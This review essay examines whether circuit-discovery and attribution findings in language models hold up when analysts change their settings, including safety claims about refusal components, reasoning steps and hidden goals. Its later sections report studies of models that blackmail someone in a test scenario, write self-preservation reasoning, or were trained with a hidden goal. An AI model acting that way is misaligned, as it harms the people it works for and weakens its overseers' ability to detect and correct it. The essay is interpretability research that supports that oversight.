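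Bayat Makou and colleagues checked how their cut-off affected their conclusion. Raising or lowering it by one setting changed the size of a circuit by a factor of two or three, but changed their main measure, how well edges found for one frequency range help in the others, by at most 5.5 percentage points. The cut-off would therefore have affected a claim about how many edges copying takes, but it did not affect their claim that the edges are interchangeable.

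The disagreement also has limits. When Méloux and colleagues varied several choices at once for the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small, they got 330 circuits. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any of them, so almost 99 percent of the edges were excluded under every specification. But only a handful of edges appeared in more than 80 percent of the circuits.

### Equal error with different edges

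Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and varied the method, with these results for Greater-Than in the instruction-following Llama model. The "median" circuit, which represents the whole group, is the same as the circuit in the sixth row here. The number of shared edges can be calculated from the published sizes and overlaps.

| Scoring method | Combining scores | Replacement | Edges | Shared with median circuit | Overlap | Circuit error |
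|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 23 | 15 | 0.417 | 0.20 |
| Gradient at both ends | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 16 | 13 | 0.419 | 0.20 |
| Integrated, over activations | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 17 | 4 | 0.098 | 0.20 |
| Integrated, over inputs | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 16 | 16 | 0.571 | 0.20 |
| Integrated, over inputs | Median | Corrupted prompt | 10 | 3 | 0.086 | 0.20 |
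| Integrated, over inputs | Sum | Average | 28 | 28 | 1.000 | 0.19 |
| Integrated, over inputs | Sum | Average per position | 33 | 14 | 0.298 | 0.41 |

A circuit can have a low overlap with the median circuit because it differs in size or because it contains different edges. The circuit in the fourth row lies entirely inside the median circuit, and its overlap is only 0.571 because it is smaller. The circuit in the fifth row shares three of its ten edges with the median circuit, so the two cover mostly different parts of the model. Yet six of the seven circuits have an error of 0.19 or 0.20.

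One interpretation is that the model has several routes to the same answer and each circuit captures one of them. This would be the same kind of non-identifiability as in the XOR network.

Another possible explanation is that the circuits are too small to affect Llama's output much, so the test mostly measures what the model does when everything is corrupted. All five circuits tested with activations from corrupted prompts have the same error, and their predicted probabilities differ from the whole model's by the same amount to two digits. On indirect object identification, the same five methods gave circuits of 3 to 12 edges, all with an error of 0.69. Reporting the error of an empty circuit would settle the question.

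The replacement value affects the error too. On indirect object identification, two of the seven specifications selected the same six edges, but one had an error of 0.69 and the other 0.82. The difference must therefore come from the test, most likely from replacing the rest of the model with corrupted activations in one case and averages in the other.

Bayat Makou and colleagues provide stronger evidence for interchangeable circuits because they checked that their circuits affected the model's performance. Each circuit outperformed 100 random ones with the same number of edges, and removing it reduced copying accuracy to almost zero. In the four larger models, circuits from repeated runs on the same frequency range had average overlaps of only 0.39 to 0.59. But the edges common to most frequency ranges were enough for at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance, so most of the differences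 were in edges the circuits didn't need. The researchers also trained small models to follow two rules with different components, and their tests detected the difference.

Overlap can also mislead in the other direction. Hanna and colleagues compared a circuit for naming the country of a capital city with one for naming the category of a thing, such as "gems" for diamonds. Their node overlap was 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit only 0.2 on the category task. A single overlap figure cannot capture this asymmetry, which probably arises because the category circuit is much larger.

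In newer models, the scoring method can influence a circuit more than the task does. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared two scoring methods on five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. One was edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, and the other was relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different backward signal. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average. Circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average when both came from the integrated-gradients method, largely because that method kept selecting the same feedforward blocks.

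Li and Subramani also varied the size of the components. With whole heads and feedforward blocks, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did. With single neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. An analyst would therefore conclude that each task has its own circuit when using neurons, but not when using the larger components. However, the neurons were less consistent from prompt to prompt. Neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's prompts typically made up only 4 percent of a single prompt's circuit, compared with 89 percent for the larger components. When Li and Subramani required a component to recur in every prompt, the figure for the larger components fell to 38.5 percent on average, and almost no neurons qualified.

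## A preregistered multiverse test of circuit-level claims

Overlap figures compare edges, but people who rely on an interpretability result usually read a claim about the circuit, and two different circuits can support the same claim. In August 2026, Mahale published a preregistered multiverse analysis that measures how often the claim changes. Mahale ran circuit discovery on one model and one task with thousands of combinations of defensible settings, then turned each circuit into the kind of claim a company might put in its regulatory documents.

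### The documentation duty

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to draw up technical documentation, which must include the system's general logic (Annex IV). The Act does not ask for circuits, but Mahale argues that a provider who has to explain how a model reaches its decisions will naturally turn to interpretability research, where circuit discovery is the most developed tool. A regulator could rely on such evidence only if two competent analysts with the same model and software would produce similar explanations.

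The duty does not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that a July 2026 amendment moved the start date for the high-risk systems in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These are stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education and migration. For AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates, the start date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Mahale was therefore testing a way providers may use circuits in future.

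### From a circuit to a claim

The model was GPT-2 small, and the task was again indirect object identification. Mahale varied seven choices, including the activations that replace ablated ones, the metric for judging a circuit and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation. Crossing these options gave 15,840 specifications.

A rule fixed in advance set the size of each circuit, and the circuits that passed came in ten sizes, from 10 to 10,000 edges. A short program then converted each circuit into a structured claim about, among other things, its size and the layers it mainly occupies. An invented example is "The behaviour depends on a small number of connections, mainly in the early layers." The program is deterministic, so all the variation in the claims comes from the earlier choices. Of the 15,840 specifications, 7,561 produced a claim.

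Mahale summarised the claims with the modal share and the flip rate. If N specifications produce claims and n_c of them produce claim c, the flip rate is

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1)).

The fraction is the chance that two different specifications, drawn at random, lead to the same claim. Suppose ten specifications split 5, 4 and 1 among three claims. The sum is 5 × 4 + 4 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 32, and N(N − 1) is 90, so the flip rate is 1 − 32/90, or 0.644. The modal share is 0.5. If the ten had split 5 and 5, the modal share would still be 0.5, because it ignores how the other specifications divide, but the flip rate would be 0.556.

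Across the 7,561 specifications, the flip rate was 0.732 and the modal share 0.411. Two analysts who chose settings at random would therefore disagree almost as often as if each had picked one of four claims at random, which would give a flip rate of 0.75. The claims named early layers in 47.9 percent of cases and late layers in 43.6 percent. Even if the claims had named only the layers, at least 57 percent of pairs of specifications would have disagreed.

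The 95 percent confidence interval for the flip rate is narrow, from 0.725 to 0.738. It reflects only the number of specifications, so it doesn't measure how much the rate would change with another model or task.

The choice of metric had the largest effect, but standardising it did not remove the disagreement. Among specifications with the same metric, Mahale still found a flip rate of 0.594. *CIRCUS* (2026) also reports that different analyst choices yield different circuits, in models with one to two billion parameters and short factual prompts. The disagreement is therefore not limited to GPT-2 small, although *CIRCUS* compares edges rather than claims.

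### How much of the disagreement is about size

The flip rate fell furthest, to 0.275, when Mahale compared only circuits of the same size. Size was a result of the seven choices, not one of them. About 79 percent of all pairs differ in size, and the published figures imply that these pairs disagree 85 percent of the time. A claim that mentions size will differ between a 10-edge circuit and a 10,000-edge one. When Mahale compared same-size circuits and also removed size from the wording of the claims, the flip rate was 0.271, still above the preregistered threshold.

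Mahale repeated the exercise with random sets of edges. With size held fixed, their flip rate was 0.423, so real circuits agreed with each other more than random ones did. But the order depends on the size:

| Edges in the circuit | Specifications | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 0.454 | 0.733 |
| 20 | 489 | 0.338 | 0.662 |
| 50 | 519 | 0.464 | 0.731 |
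| 100 | 242 | 0.579 | 0.658 |
| 200 | 199 | 0.512 | 0.637 |
| 500 | 236 | 0.426 | 0.142 |
| 1,000 | 380 | 0.513 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 312 | 0.571 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0 | 0 |

Random circuits of 1,000 or more edges always led to the same claim. A random sample that large spreads over the model's layers in nearly the same way every time, and a program that describes circuits by layer will describe them all alike, so this consistency is not a sign of quality. At these sizes, a flip rate above that of random circuits shows that discovery concentrates on particular parts of the model, and that those parts vary with the settings.

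The averages of 0.275 and 0.423 also depend on an aggregation choice. They weight each size by its number of pairs, so the ten-edge circuits supply more than half of the total and the 10,000-edge circuits another 36 percent. The average for discovered circuits falls to 0.07 without the ten-edge circuits and rises to 0.45 without the two largest sizes. Weighting every size equally reverses the order of the two averages, giving 0.39 for discovered circuits and 0.36 for random ones. The rows of the table are therefore more informative than either average.

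Differences in size also explain much of the low overlap between circuits. Mahale reports a median Jaccard overlap of 4 percent and calls the circuits nearly disjoint. But a ten-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge circuit has an overlap of only 0.1 percent with it. By the counts in the table, size differences alone keep the overlap at or below 4 percent for 47 percent of all pairs, so the median would be close to 4 percent even if every smaller circuit were part of every larger one.

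### Would a competent analyst file these circuits?

Mahale's argument is about analysts who each make defensible choices, so it matters whether anyone would defend the results. The ten-edge circuits make up a third of the specifications that produced a claim. Accuracy rose with circuit size, from 0.51 to 0.95. If "correct" means giving the right name a higher logit than the wrong one, chance accuracy is 0.5, which the smallest circuits barely exceeded, while the whole model scores above 0.99.

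Ten edges can connect at most 20 components, too few to include all 26 attention heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit for the task. Automated discovery can find most of those heads if it keeps enough edges. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports that ordinary discovery on GPT-2 returned 61 heads, including 25 of the 26. A random choice of 61 of the model's 144 heads would include about 11 of the 26. The other 36 heads that discovery returned have no published role, so an analyst would need to do further work to explain even this circuit.

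A circuit at the opposite extreme, with 10,000 edges, is no more useful. It contains almost a third of the model's connections, so even if it is faithful, a provider who submitted it would have explained very little.

An analyst preparing a regulatory document would presumably check that a circuit performs the task, and a preregistered rule could have required this. In the study's defense, researchers do publish very small circuits. Several of the Llama circuits that Méloux and colleagues compared had between 3 and 12 edges. Mahale had also fixed the rules beforehand, so discarding inconvenient circuits afterwards would have been the kind of flexibility the study set out to measure.

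Excluding the smallest size and the two largest leaves 2,377 specifications with 20 to 2,000 edges. Among these, 46 percent of same-size pairs disagree, and the flip rate is at least 0.338 at each size. We chose this range after seeing the table, and some of the smaller circuits in it may also perform poorly. Still, the disagreement does not come only from circuits that nobody would submit.

Mahale's rules rejected 52.3 percent of the specifications, and rejected more for some metrics than for others. Uneven discards can lower the flip rate even when the metrics disagree as much as before. In a hypothetical case, 100 specifications with one metric all point to early layers and 100 with another all point to late layers, so the flip rate is 0.50. If 90 of the second group are rejected, the rate drops to 0.17, although the two metrics still disagree completely. Uneven discards can also raise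 the flip rate by removing specifications that gave the most common claim. The figure of 0.732 therefore describes only the specifications that survived, and it is unknown whether the others would have raised or lowered it.

Mahale calls the flip rate a lower bound on the disagreement across all defensible choices, because the software lacks some options that researchers use, such as optimal ablation. This does not follow, since extra specifications would lower the rate if most of them gave the most common claim. The software also failed to run one of the seven discovery objectives in its documentation, even on its standard example.

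To test whether the result generalises to a second model, Mahale preregistered a replication on Pythia-160m, with 924 combinations of discovery settings, three random seeds instead of five, and criteria for a failed replication. Mahale had not run it when the paper appeared. A second task was also at the design stage.

### Do different circuits compute different things?

Circuits with different edges might still carry out the same computation, in which case the disagreement would lie in the description rather than in the model. Mahale tested this by checking whether pairs of circuits got the same prompts right and wrong. They agreed on 60.3 percent of prompts. To correct for agreement by chance, Mahale used Cohen's kappa:

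κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Here it was 0.015, which implies a chance agreement of 59.7 percent. The circuits were right about similar numbers of prompts, but the prompts they got right overlapped little more than they would by chance. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

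However, kappa is hard to interpret when circuits perform very badly or very well. If a circuit carries almost no information about the task, the name it outputs depends on the replacement activations. These activations differ between specifications, so two such circuits may agree no more often than expected by chance.

When accuracy is nearly perfect, kappa depends on a handful of errors. Suppose two circuits each fail on 5 of 100 prompts. Chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05², or 0.905. If the circuits share no errors, they agree on 90 prompts, but kappa is −0.05. If they share one, they agree on 92 and kappa is 0.16.

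Mahale found a kappa between 0.016 and 0.047 at every size, including the intermediate ones, where neither problem needs to be severe. This is the study's best evidence for real differences in function. The preregistered comparison is weaker. Mahale subtracted the rate at which circuits disagreed about prompts (0.397) from the flip rate of the claims (0.732) and took the gap of 0.334 to mean that the claims differ more than the mechanisms. But claims have more ways to differ, because a claim can take many values while a circuit's answer is only right or wrong. When Mahale held size fixed, the gap fell short of the preregistered minimum of 0.10 at six of the ten sizes and was negative at five of those.

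### The case for one mechanism

In June 2026, Bayat Makou and colleagues argued that structural differences between circuits are often a by-product of how the circuits are discovered. They tested five Pythia models on prompts with five unrelated words, a target word and ten distractors, followed by the same five words again. The models had to produce the target. All the words in a prompt came from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture. Using three datasets for each of these five conditions, the researchers obtained 75 circuits across the five models.

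A comparison of edges suggested that the models handle rare and common words differently. Circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, by 0.013 to 0.032, and the difference was statistically reliable in every model. If the models used different mechanisms for different bands, the edges found only for rare words should help mainly with rare words.

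The researchers started with the edges common to all five bands and added those found for only one. In Pythia-1.4b, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the band the added edges came from and almost as much, 73 points, on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by only 1 point. The band-specific edges had no effect on their own, and 87 to 93 percent of them appeared in just one of three repeated runs.

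In the four models above 70 million parameters, the edges common to at least three of the five conditions were enough for at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Edges common to all five conditions recovered only 14 percent of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-1.4b. Requiring edges to appear in all five would therefore have suggested that the circuits share little that works, whereas the majority rule shows that they share nearly everything they need. *CIRCUS* also sorts edges by how often they recur across settings, and notes that the frequencies depend on which settings the analyst includes.

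Circuits from repeated runs could also be used interchangeably. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21 to 27 percent of edges recurred in all three runs for a band, yet each circuit performed about as well on the other runs' test data as on its own.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then replaced the model's whole internal state at the last position with the state from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output followed the new state at least 94 percent of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the bands matched. They reported the layer where the swap worked best, which was usually near the end of the model, where the state may already contain the answer. The swap therefore shows that the model stores answers for rare and common words in the same form, but not that it finds them in the same way.

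The small models trained to follow two rules gave very different results. These models had to copy a word from the prompt after one cue, and ignore the prompt and recall a memorised answer after another. In the six models that learned both rules and used different components for each, the overlap between circuits was 0.79 within a rule and 0.21 between rules, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. This shows only that the tests work in small models built to have two mechanisms.

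A smaller study of subject–verb agreement produced another 75 circuits. The edges found in most conditions again recovered, on average, between 99.6 and 103.8 percent of the circuits' accuracy.

### Where the two studies conflict

Both studies found that circuit discovery returns different edges under different conditions, and neither supports treating one discovered circuit as the only one. But Bayat Makou and colleagues varied the words in the prompts and kept most of the analysis fixed, while Mahale varied the analysis on a fixed task. So even if rare and common words share a mechanism, two metrics or two kinds of ablation might not both find it.

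Bayat Makou and colleagues tried another discovery method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. Its circuits had an overlap of only 0.28 to 0.60 with the original ones, and they too showed no consistent advantage on their own band. But at the same size, the new circuits reached only 2 to 15 percent of the model's accuracy in the four larger models, compared with 79 to 99 percent for the original method. The new method needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to reach half the model's accuracy. This supports Mahale's concern that the choice of method matters. It also suggests that many of the small circuits in Mahale's results may disagree because they don't work.

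The two papers conflict directly over what low agreement on individual prompts implies. Mahale takes a kappa of 0.015 as evidence against interchangeable circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues also found a kappa near zero for pairs from the same band, and 0.15 to 0.27 for pairs from different bands, but they regard their circuits as interchangeable. In the four larger models, these circuits agreed on 78 to 93 percent of prompts.

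It is odd that circuits from the same band agree less, possibly because they always came from different datasets, each with its own test prompts. If the researchers paired prompts from different datasets by position, kappa would be near zero however similar the circuits were. The figure for different bands would then be the fairer benchmark, and Mahale's circuits fall well below it. That could be because many of them are near chance, because the tasks differ, or because different settings actually select different mechanisms.

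The last possibility is plausible for this task, given the backup heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit. Other evidence points towards a common set of components. *Beyond Patching* uses a method based on gradients rather than patching and identifies seven heads that matter specifically for the task, all in layers 7 to 10 of a model with layers numbered 0 to 11. Six of them are in Wang and colleagues' circuit, compared with about one expected by chance. This fits the claims that name late layers but doesn't refute those that name early ones, because the method looked for task-specific components and early layers may do work that many tasks need.

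Redundancy can also make one mechanism look like several. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked three models with one to two billion parameters questions such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King* (Scar). For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question, here who the main character is (Simba). The models then usually preferred the simpler question's answer.

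Yavuz tested all 4,096 possible subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. Two analysts could therefore each find a different one of these subsets and report zero overlap. But a subset's effect was roughly proportional to the sum of its neurons' separate effects, so the two subsets look more like samples from one pool of neurons, each large enough to change the answer, than like rival mechanisms.

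The answer is easier to change when the model is less confident. Separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the correct answer led by less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose the 4-logit cut-off after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs checking on new questions.

Applying Bayat Makou and colleagues' tests to Mahale's circuits could settle the conflict. A researcher would keep only the circuits that perform the task well, collect the edges that appear in most of them, and measure how much of the performance these edges recover. If they recover nearly all of it, the circuits found with different settings are parts of one mechanism. If they recover little, and edges found with one setting do not improve circuits found with another, the results would support Mahale's interpretation.

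Even the first outcome would not make the claims in Mahale's study reliable. A claim that a behaviour depends mainly on early layers describes the edges an analyst selected, and it can be wrong even when the circuit performs perfectly. A claim about the algorithm might be more reliable. In the copying task, models are known to use heads that attend to the previous token and heads that find an earlier match and copy what followed it. Between 85 and 100 percent of this mechanism lay in the edges common to all five conditions. An analyst could have described the same mechanism for every frequency band, even though the lists of edges differed.

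## Whether safety-relevant claims survive reanalysis

Claims about why a model refuses dangerous requests, or whether it has a hidden goal, can influence which models developers release and what they monitor, whereas a mistaken claim about how GPT-2 small handles two names does little harm. Analysts make the same kinds of choices in reaching both, but the safety claims usually involve larger models and outcomes that are harder to score than the difference between two logits.

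### Where refusal is located

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but later training on other tasks can accidentally weaken this behaviour. If a small part of the model were responsible for refusals, developers could leave that part unchanged during later training. Several groups have looked for such a part.

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, claim that a few of the 1,024 attention heads in Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat have an outsized effect on refusals. They ablated each head and scored it by how much this changed the model's internal representation of harmful requests. The score has no sign, so a head can rank highly even if ablating it doesn't make the model more likely to comply, so they also checked the model's answers.

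Zhou and colleagues tried two forms of ablation, and the two top-ten lists of attention heads had very few in common. Over a whole set of requests, the heads chosen with one form had a large effect on refusals, while those chosen with the other had almost none, so the claim that a few heads matter a great deal survived under only one form. Zhou and colleagues think the two forms interfere with different functions of a head. That is plausible, but it means that a head is a "safety head" only relative to a form of ablation. Under both forms, Llama-2-7b-chat shares many of its top heads with Vicuna, a chat model built on the same base.

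Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) make a similar claim about neurons in feedforward blocks in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*. They gave three models safety training and scored each neuron by the root mean square difference between its activations before and after. They then copied the activations of the top 20,000 neurons, 3 to 6 percent of the total, from the safer version of each model into the earlier version. This recovered more than 90 percent of the safer version's safety performance. Copying the activations of random neurons from the same layers had no effect.

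This claim held under the alternatives that Chen and colleagues tried. Five training runs with different random seeds gave sets of neurons that overlapped by more than 95 percent, whereas two random sets of that size in Llama-2 would overlap by about 6 percent. Comparing different versions of the model did not fundamentally change the results. Scoring neurons on the prompt instead of the response gave less stable results.

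However, the safety training adjusted only the feedforward blocks, so the analysis could not have found safety neurons in attention heads. The comparison with random neurons was also lenient. The top neurons are by definition those whose activations differ most between the two versions, so copying them changes the model more. A stricter control would match the size of the change. About 15,000 of the top neurons also ranked at the top when Chen and colleagues trained for helpfulness, so the name "safety neurons" overstates how specific they are to safety.

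Other studies disagree about where such components lie. Chen and colleagues found them mostly in the deep layers of Llama-2 and Mistral, but in the first and last layers of Gemma. *Tripwire* (2026) selects 2,500 neurons by a different rule and finds that they are most common in layers 12 to 16 of Llama-2's 32. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) notes that some earlier work puts safety neurons in feedforward blocks and some in attention. In Arora and colleagues' tests, Matryoshka attribution barely localised refusal in a one-billion-parameter model, but pointed to the second quarter of the layers in an eight-billion-parameter model.

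Two papers disagree about which components contribute most to refusal, and part of the disagreement may come from aggregation. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) reports that attention components make the largest individual contributions, while feedforward contributions are smaller and more spread out. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which uses edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, assigns refusal mostly to feedforward outputs. Both findings could be true of the same model if, for example, two attention heads contribute 1.0 each and thirty feedforward blocks contribute 0.2 each. Attention then ranks higher by maximum, but the feedforward blocks rank higher by sum, 6.0 to 2.0.

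Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, ran the most direct reanalysis. They took four published methods, kept the original settings, and changed the harmful requests used to find the "safety region". For three of the methods, they measured a ten-way version of Jaccard overlap, in which a part counts as shared only if all ten datasets select it. One of the three comes with two scores, SNIP and Wanda:

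| Method | Parts it selects | Overlap | Overlap without parts that matter for ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Single weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Rows or columns of weights | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | Weights in a small add-on trained for safety | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

Li and colleagues conclude that current methods do not find a stable region, but a ten-way overlap can be low even when the datasets share most of their selected parts. If each dataset selects 100 parts, of which 80 are common to all ten datasets and 20 are unique to that dataset, any two selections overlap by 80/120, or 0.67, but all ten overlap by only 80/280, or 0.29. SNIP's result for Llama-2-7b-chat is also 0.29 when it keeps the top 1 percent of weights, so a large stable core is still possible there. On the same assumptions,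 NLSR's lowest result, 0.01, would leave a core of only about 9 parts in 100.

The more damaging result is in the last column, where the overlap fell sharply once Li and colleagues removed the parts that also matter for ordinary tasks. This suggests that much of the stable core is not specific to safety. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. In five Llama and Qwen models, they found no linear subspace that affected safety alone. The directions in which safety training had changed the weights most also amplified the effects of later training, whether useful or harmful.

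An analyst who drew fresh samples from only one source could have wrongly concluded that the region was stable. Nine of Li and colleagues' ten datasets came from one source. In one test of SafeNeuron on Llama 3, adding the last of these nine lowered the overlap by only 3.3 percent, but adding the original study's dataset last lowered it by 23.7 percent.

The fourth method comes from *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), by Shen Li and others, which claims that a few consecutive middle layers are crucial for telling harmful requests from ordinary ones. The method first compares the model's internal vectors for the two kinds of request. In all four models tested, the vectors began to diverge at about the same depth with nine new sets of harmful requests. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) also finds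 this pattern.

The second step looks for the exact boundaries by counting how many harmless requests, such as "How to kill a Python process?", the model refuses. This step did not replicate. The original code for counting refusals was unavailable, so Li and colleagues tried keywords and a GPT-4 judge, but neither reproduced the published count for Llama 2. With new datasets, the candidates for the upper boundary in Llama 2 included layers 16, 20, 24 and 29. Only the coarse claim about middle layers survived, and it needs one more control. Harmful requests resemble one another in topic, and other questions that share a topic, such as medical or legal ones, might also diverge from ordinary questions in the middle layers.

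Developers who want to protect a safety region during later training need the fine-grained claim, because they have to know which weights to freeze. The evidence on freezing is mixed too. Li and colleagues cite two studies in which freezing preserved safety and one in which it didn't.

### Which reasoning steps drive an answer

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) claims that a few sentences in this reasoning have an outsized influence on the rest, typically those in which the model makes a plan or reconsiders an earlier step. The study used a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and ten hard mathematics problems, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each.

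One of the two measures of a sentence's importance involves stopping the model before and after the sentence and making it answer immediately, 100 times at each point. The importance is the difference between the two sets of answers. By this measure, sentences containing calculations matter most.

In the second, they had the model write 100 new continuations from the start of the sentence. They kept those that began with a different idea and compared the final answers with those from continuations of the original sentence. By this measure, plans and second thoughts matter most.

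In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until its thirteenth sentence proposed converting the number to decimal first, which led to 19. The second measure identifies this sentence as important, but the first misses it because a model that has to answer right after making a plan hasn't yet carried the plan out. The second measure fits the claim about influence better, but an analyst who used the first would have published a different list of important steps.

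Bogdan and colleagues also tried two methods based on attention. One measures the attention a sentence receives from later sentences, and the other blocks that attention and records the effect. Their rank correlations with the resampling results were 0.22 and 0.20. Bogdan and colleagues consider this agreement substantial, since the methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. The agreement supports the claim that important sentences exist, but with correlations this low, two methods will often disagree about which sentence in a given solution matters most. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) adds that the blocking method removes only one sentence at a time, so it can miss two sentences that make the same point.

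The rule for calling a step important also affects whether a finding holds up. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) selects consequential steps on one half of its data and checks them on the other half, using three Qwen3 models. With the paper's own selection procedure, 97 to 99 percent of the selected steps passed the check. With an ordinary significance test, only 10 to 37 percent passed, and their effects shrank to between 15 and 59 percent of the original size. The pass rates are not directly comparable because each rule used its own standard for passing, but the shrinkage shows how strongly the significance test favoured steps whose effects were inflated by chance. Choosing the best layer after seeing the scores causes the same bias.

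The claim changed again in a setting more relevant to safety. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied a scenario in which a model can blackmail someone. It used 20 reasoning traces ending in blackmail from each of four models. With the resampling measure from *Thought Anchors*, all types of sentence seemed about equally important. But models often repeat an idea after it is removed, so *Thought Branches* introduced a stricter measure that counts only continuations in which the idea never returns. With this measure, planning sentences stood out as more important. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", had almost no effect in any of the four models.

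The stricter measure favours planning sentences to some extent. A continuation that never mentions a plan to threaten someone is unlikely to end in a threat, so selecting such continuations almost guarantees a large effect. The self-preservation result is more convincing because it did not depend on such an advantage. However, it applies only to sentences the model writes. The prompt was the same for every continuation, and a model could respond to a threat to its survival in the prompt without writing about it.

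Macar and colleagues also compared different replacement sentences, a choice much like choosing a baseline. Sentences they wrote themselves or took from other contexts barely changed the rate of blackmail. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model had produced at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. An analyst who tried only handwritten edits might conclude that the written reasoning has little effect on what the model does.

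For passages in a prompt, the analyst has to decide whether to count indirect influence. Suppose an answer draws 10 percent of its attribution from passage A, 30 percent from passage B and 60 percent from a reasoning step, which itself draws 90 percent from A and 10 percent from B. If the analyst counts only direct influence, B leads A by 30 percent to 10. If the analyst also passes the reasoning step's share back to the passages, A leads with 64 percent (10 + 54) to B's 36 (30 + 6). Walker and Ewetz report that passing influence back improved faithfulness by 40 percent on average. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' AT2 avoids part of the problem because an analyst can check its predictions by deleting passages. Its advantage over a gradient method held for both sentences and single tokens.

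The claim that some steps matter much more than others has held up under reanalysis so far. Claims about which kind of step matters most changed with the measure used, and claims about a single sentence still need to be checked on new continuations.

### Whether a classifier relies on identity terms

Filters for abusive comments can learn to treat words for groups of people, such as "gay" or "Muslim", as signs of abuse. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon and colleagues (2018) tested for this by inserting different identity terms into the same template sentences and comparing the filter's outputs. This test requires no baseline, norm or pooling rule, but the researcher still has to choose the templates and identity terms.

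In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020), Kennedy and colleagues penalized classifiers during training for high attribution scores on group names. The classifiers then wrongly flagged fewer news sentences that mentioned those groups. For these classifiers, the claim of reliance on group names is based on changed predictions, so aggregating the scores with a different norm would not overturn it.

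An analyst who has only attribution scores is in a weaker position. The choice most likely to matter is which examples to average over, because identity terms are rare. Suppose a term appears in 50 of 10,000 comments and raises the logit for abuse by 2 each time. Its average score is 2 over the comments that contain it, but 0.01 over all comments. A comma that adds 0.02 to every comment would rank above it if the analyst averaged over all comments. The developer usually needs the first average, because it measures the effect on people who mention the group.

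Identity can also influence a decision through the model's written reasoning. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job candidates whose CVs differed only in the name, which suggested a Black or white man or woman. They grouped sentences in the reasoning by meaning and measured how each group changed the rate of invitations. Sentences calling a candidate overqualified, for example, strongly favoured rejection. The name affected which considerations the model wrote about, and those considerations helped explain the bias, though models almost never mention such a bias in their reasoning. An analyst who scored only the name's direct effect on the final word could miss this indirect influence.

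### Hidden goals and unfaithful reasoning

Attribution graphs are the most ambitious source of safety claims. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced the model's feedforward neurons with a learned set of features that are easier to interpret, and traced how the features contribute to one another and to the output. (Walker and Ewetz use the same term for graphs that connect tokens.)

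Two of their claims concern safety. When a user suggested an answer to a problem the model could not compute, the graph indicated that the model had worked backwards from the suggestion to find an intermediate number that fitted it. For a version of the model trained to have a hidden goal, the graph connected the goal to the model's representation of its role as an assistant.

Each graph depends on how the researchers trained the features, which connections they kept, and how they grouped related features by hand. They also held the attention patterns fixed, so a graph does not explain why a head attended where it did. How they trained the features is probably the most important choice. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of interpretability for safety, lists instability across random seeds among the weaknesses of sparse autoencoders, a closely related way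 to learn features. A good reanalysis would retrain the features, have someone else group them without seeing the original graph, and compare the new account with the original.

Lindsey and colleagues tested many of their graphs by suppressing or activating features in the original model. They reported that the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are therefore the successes, and a graph without a hidden goal would be weak evidence that the model has none.

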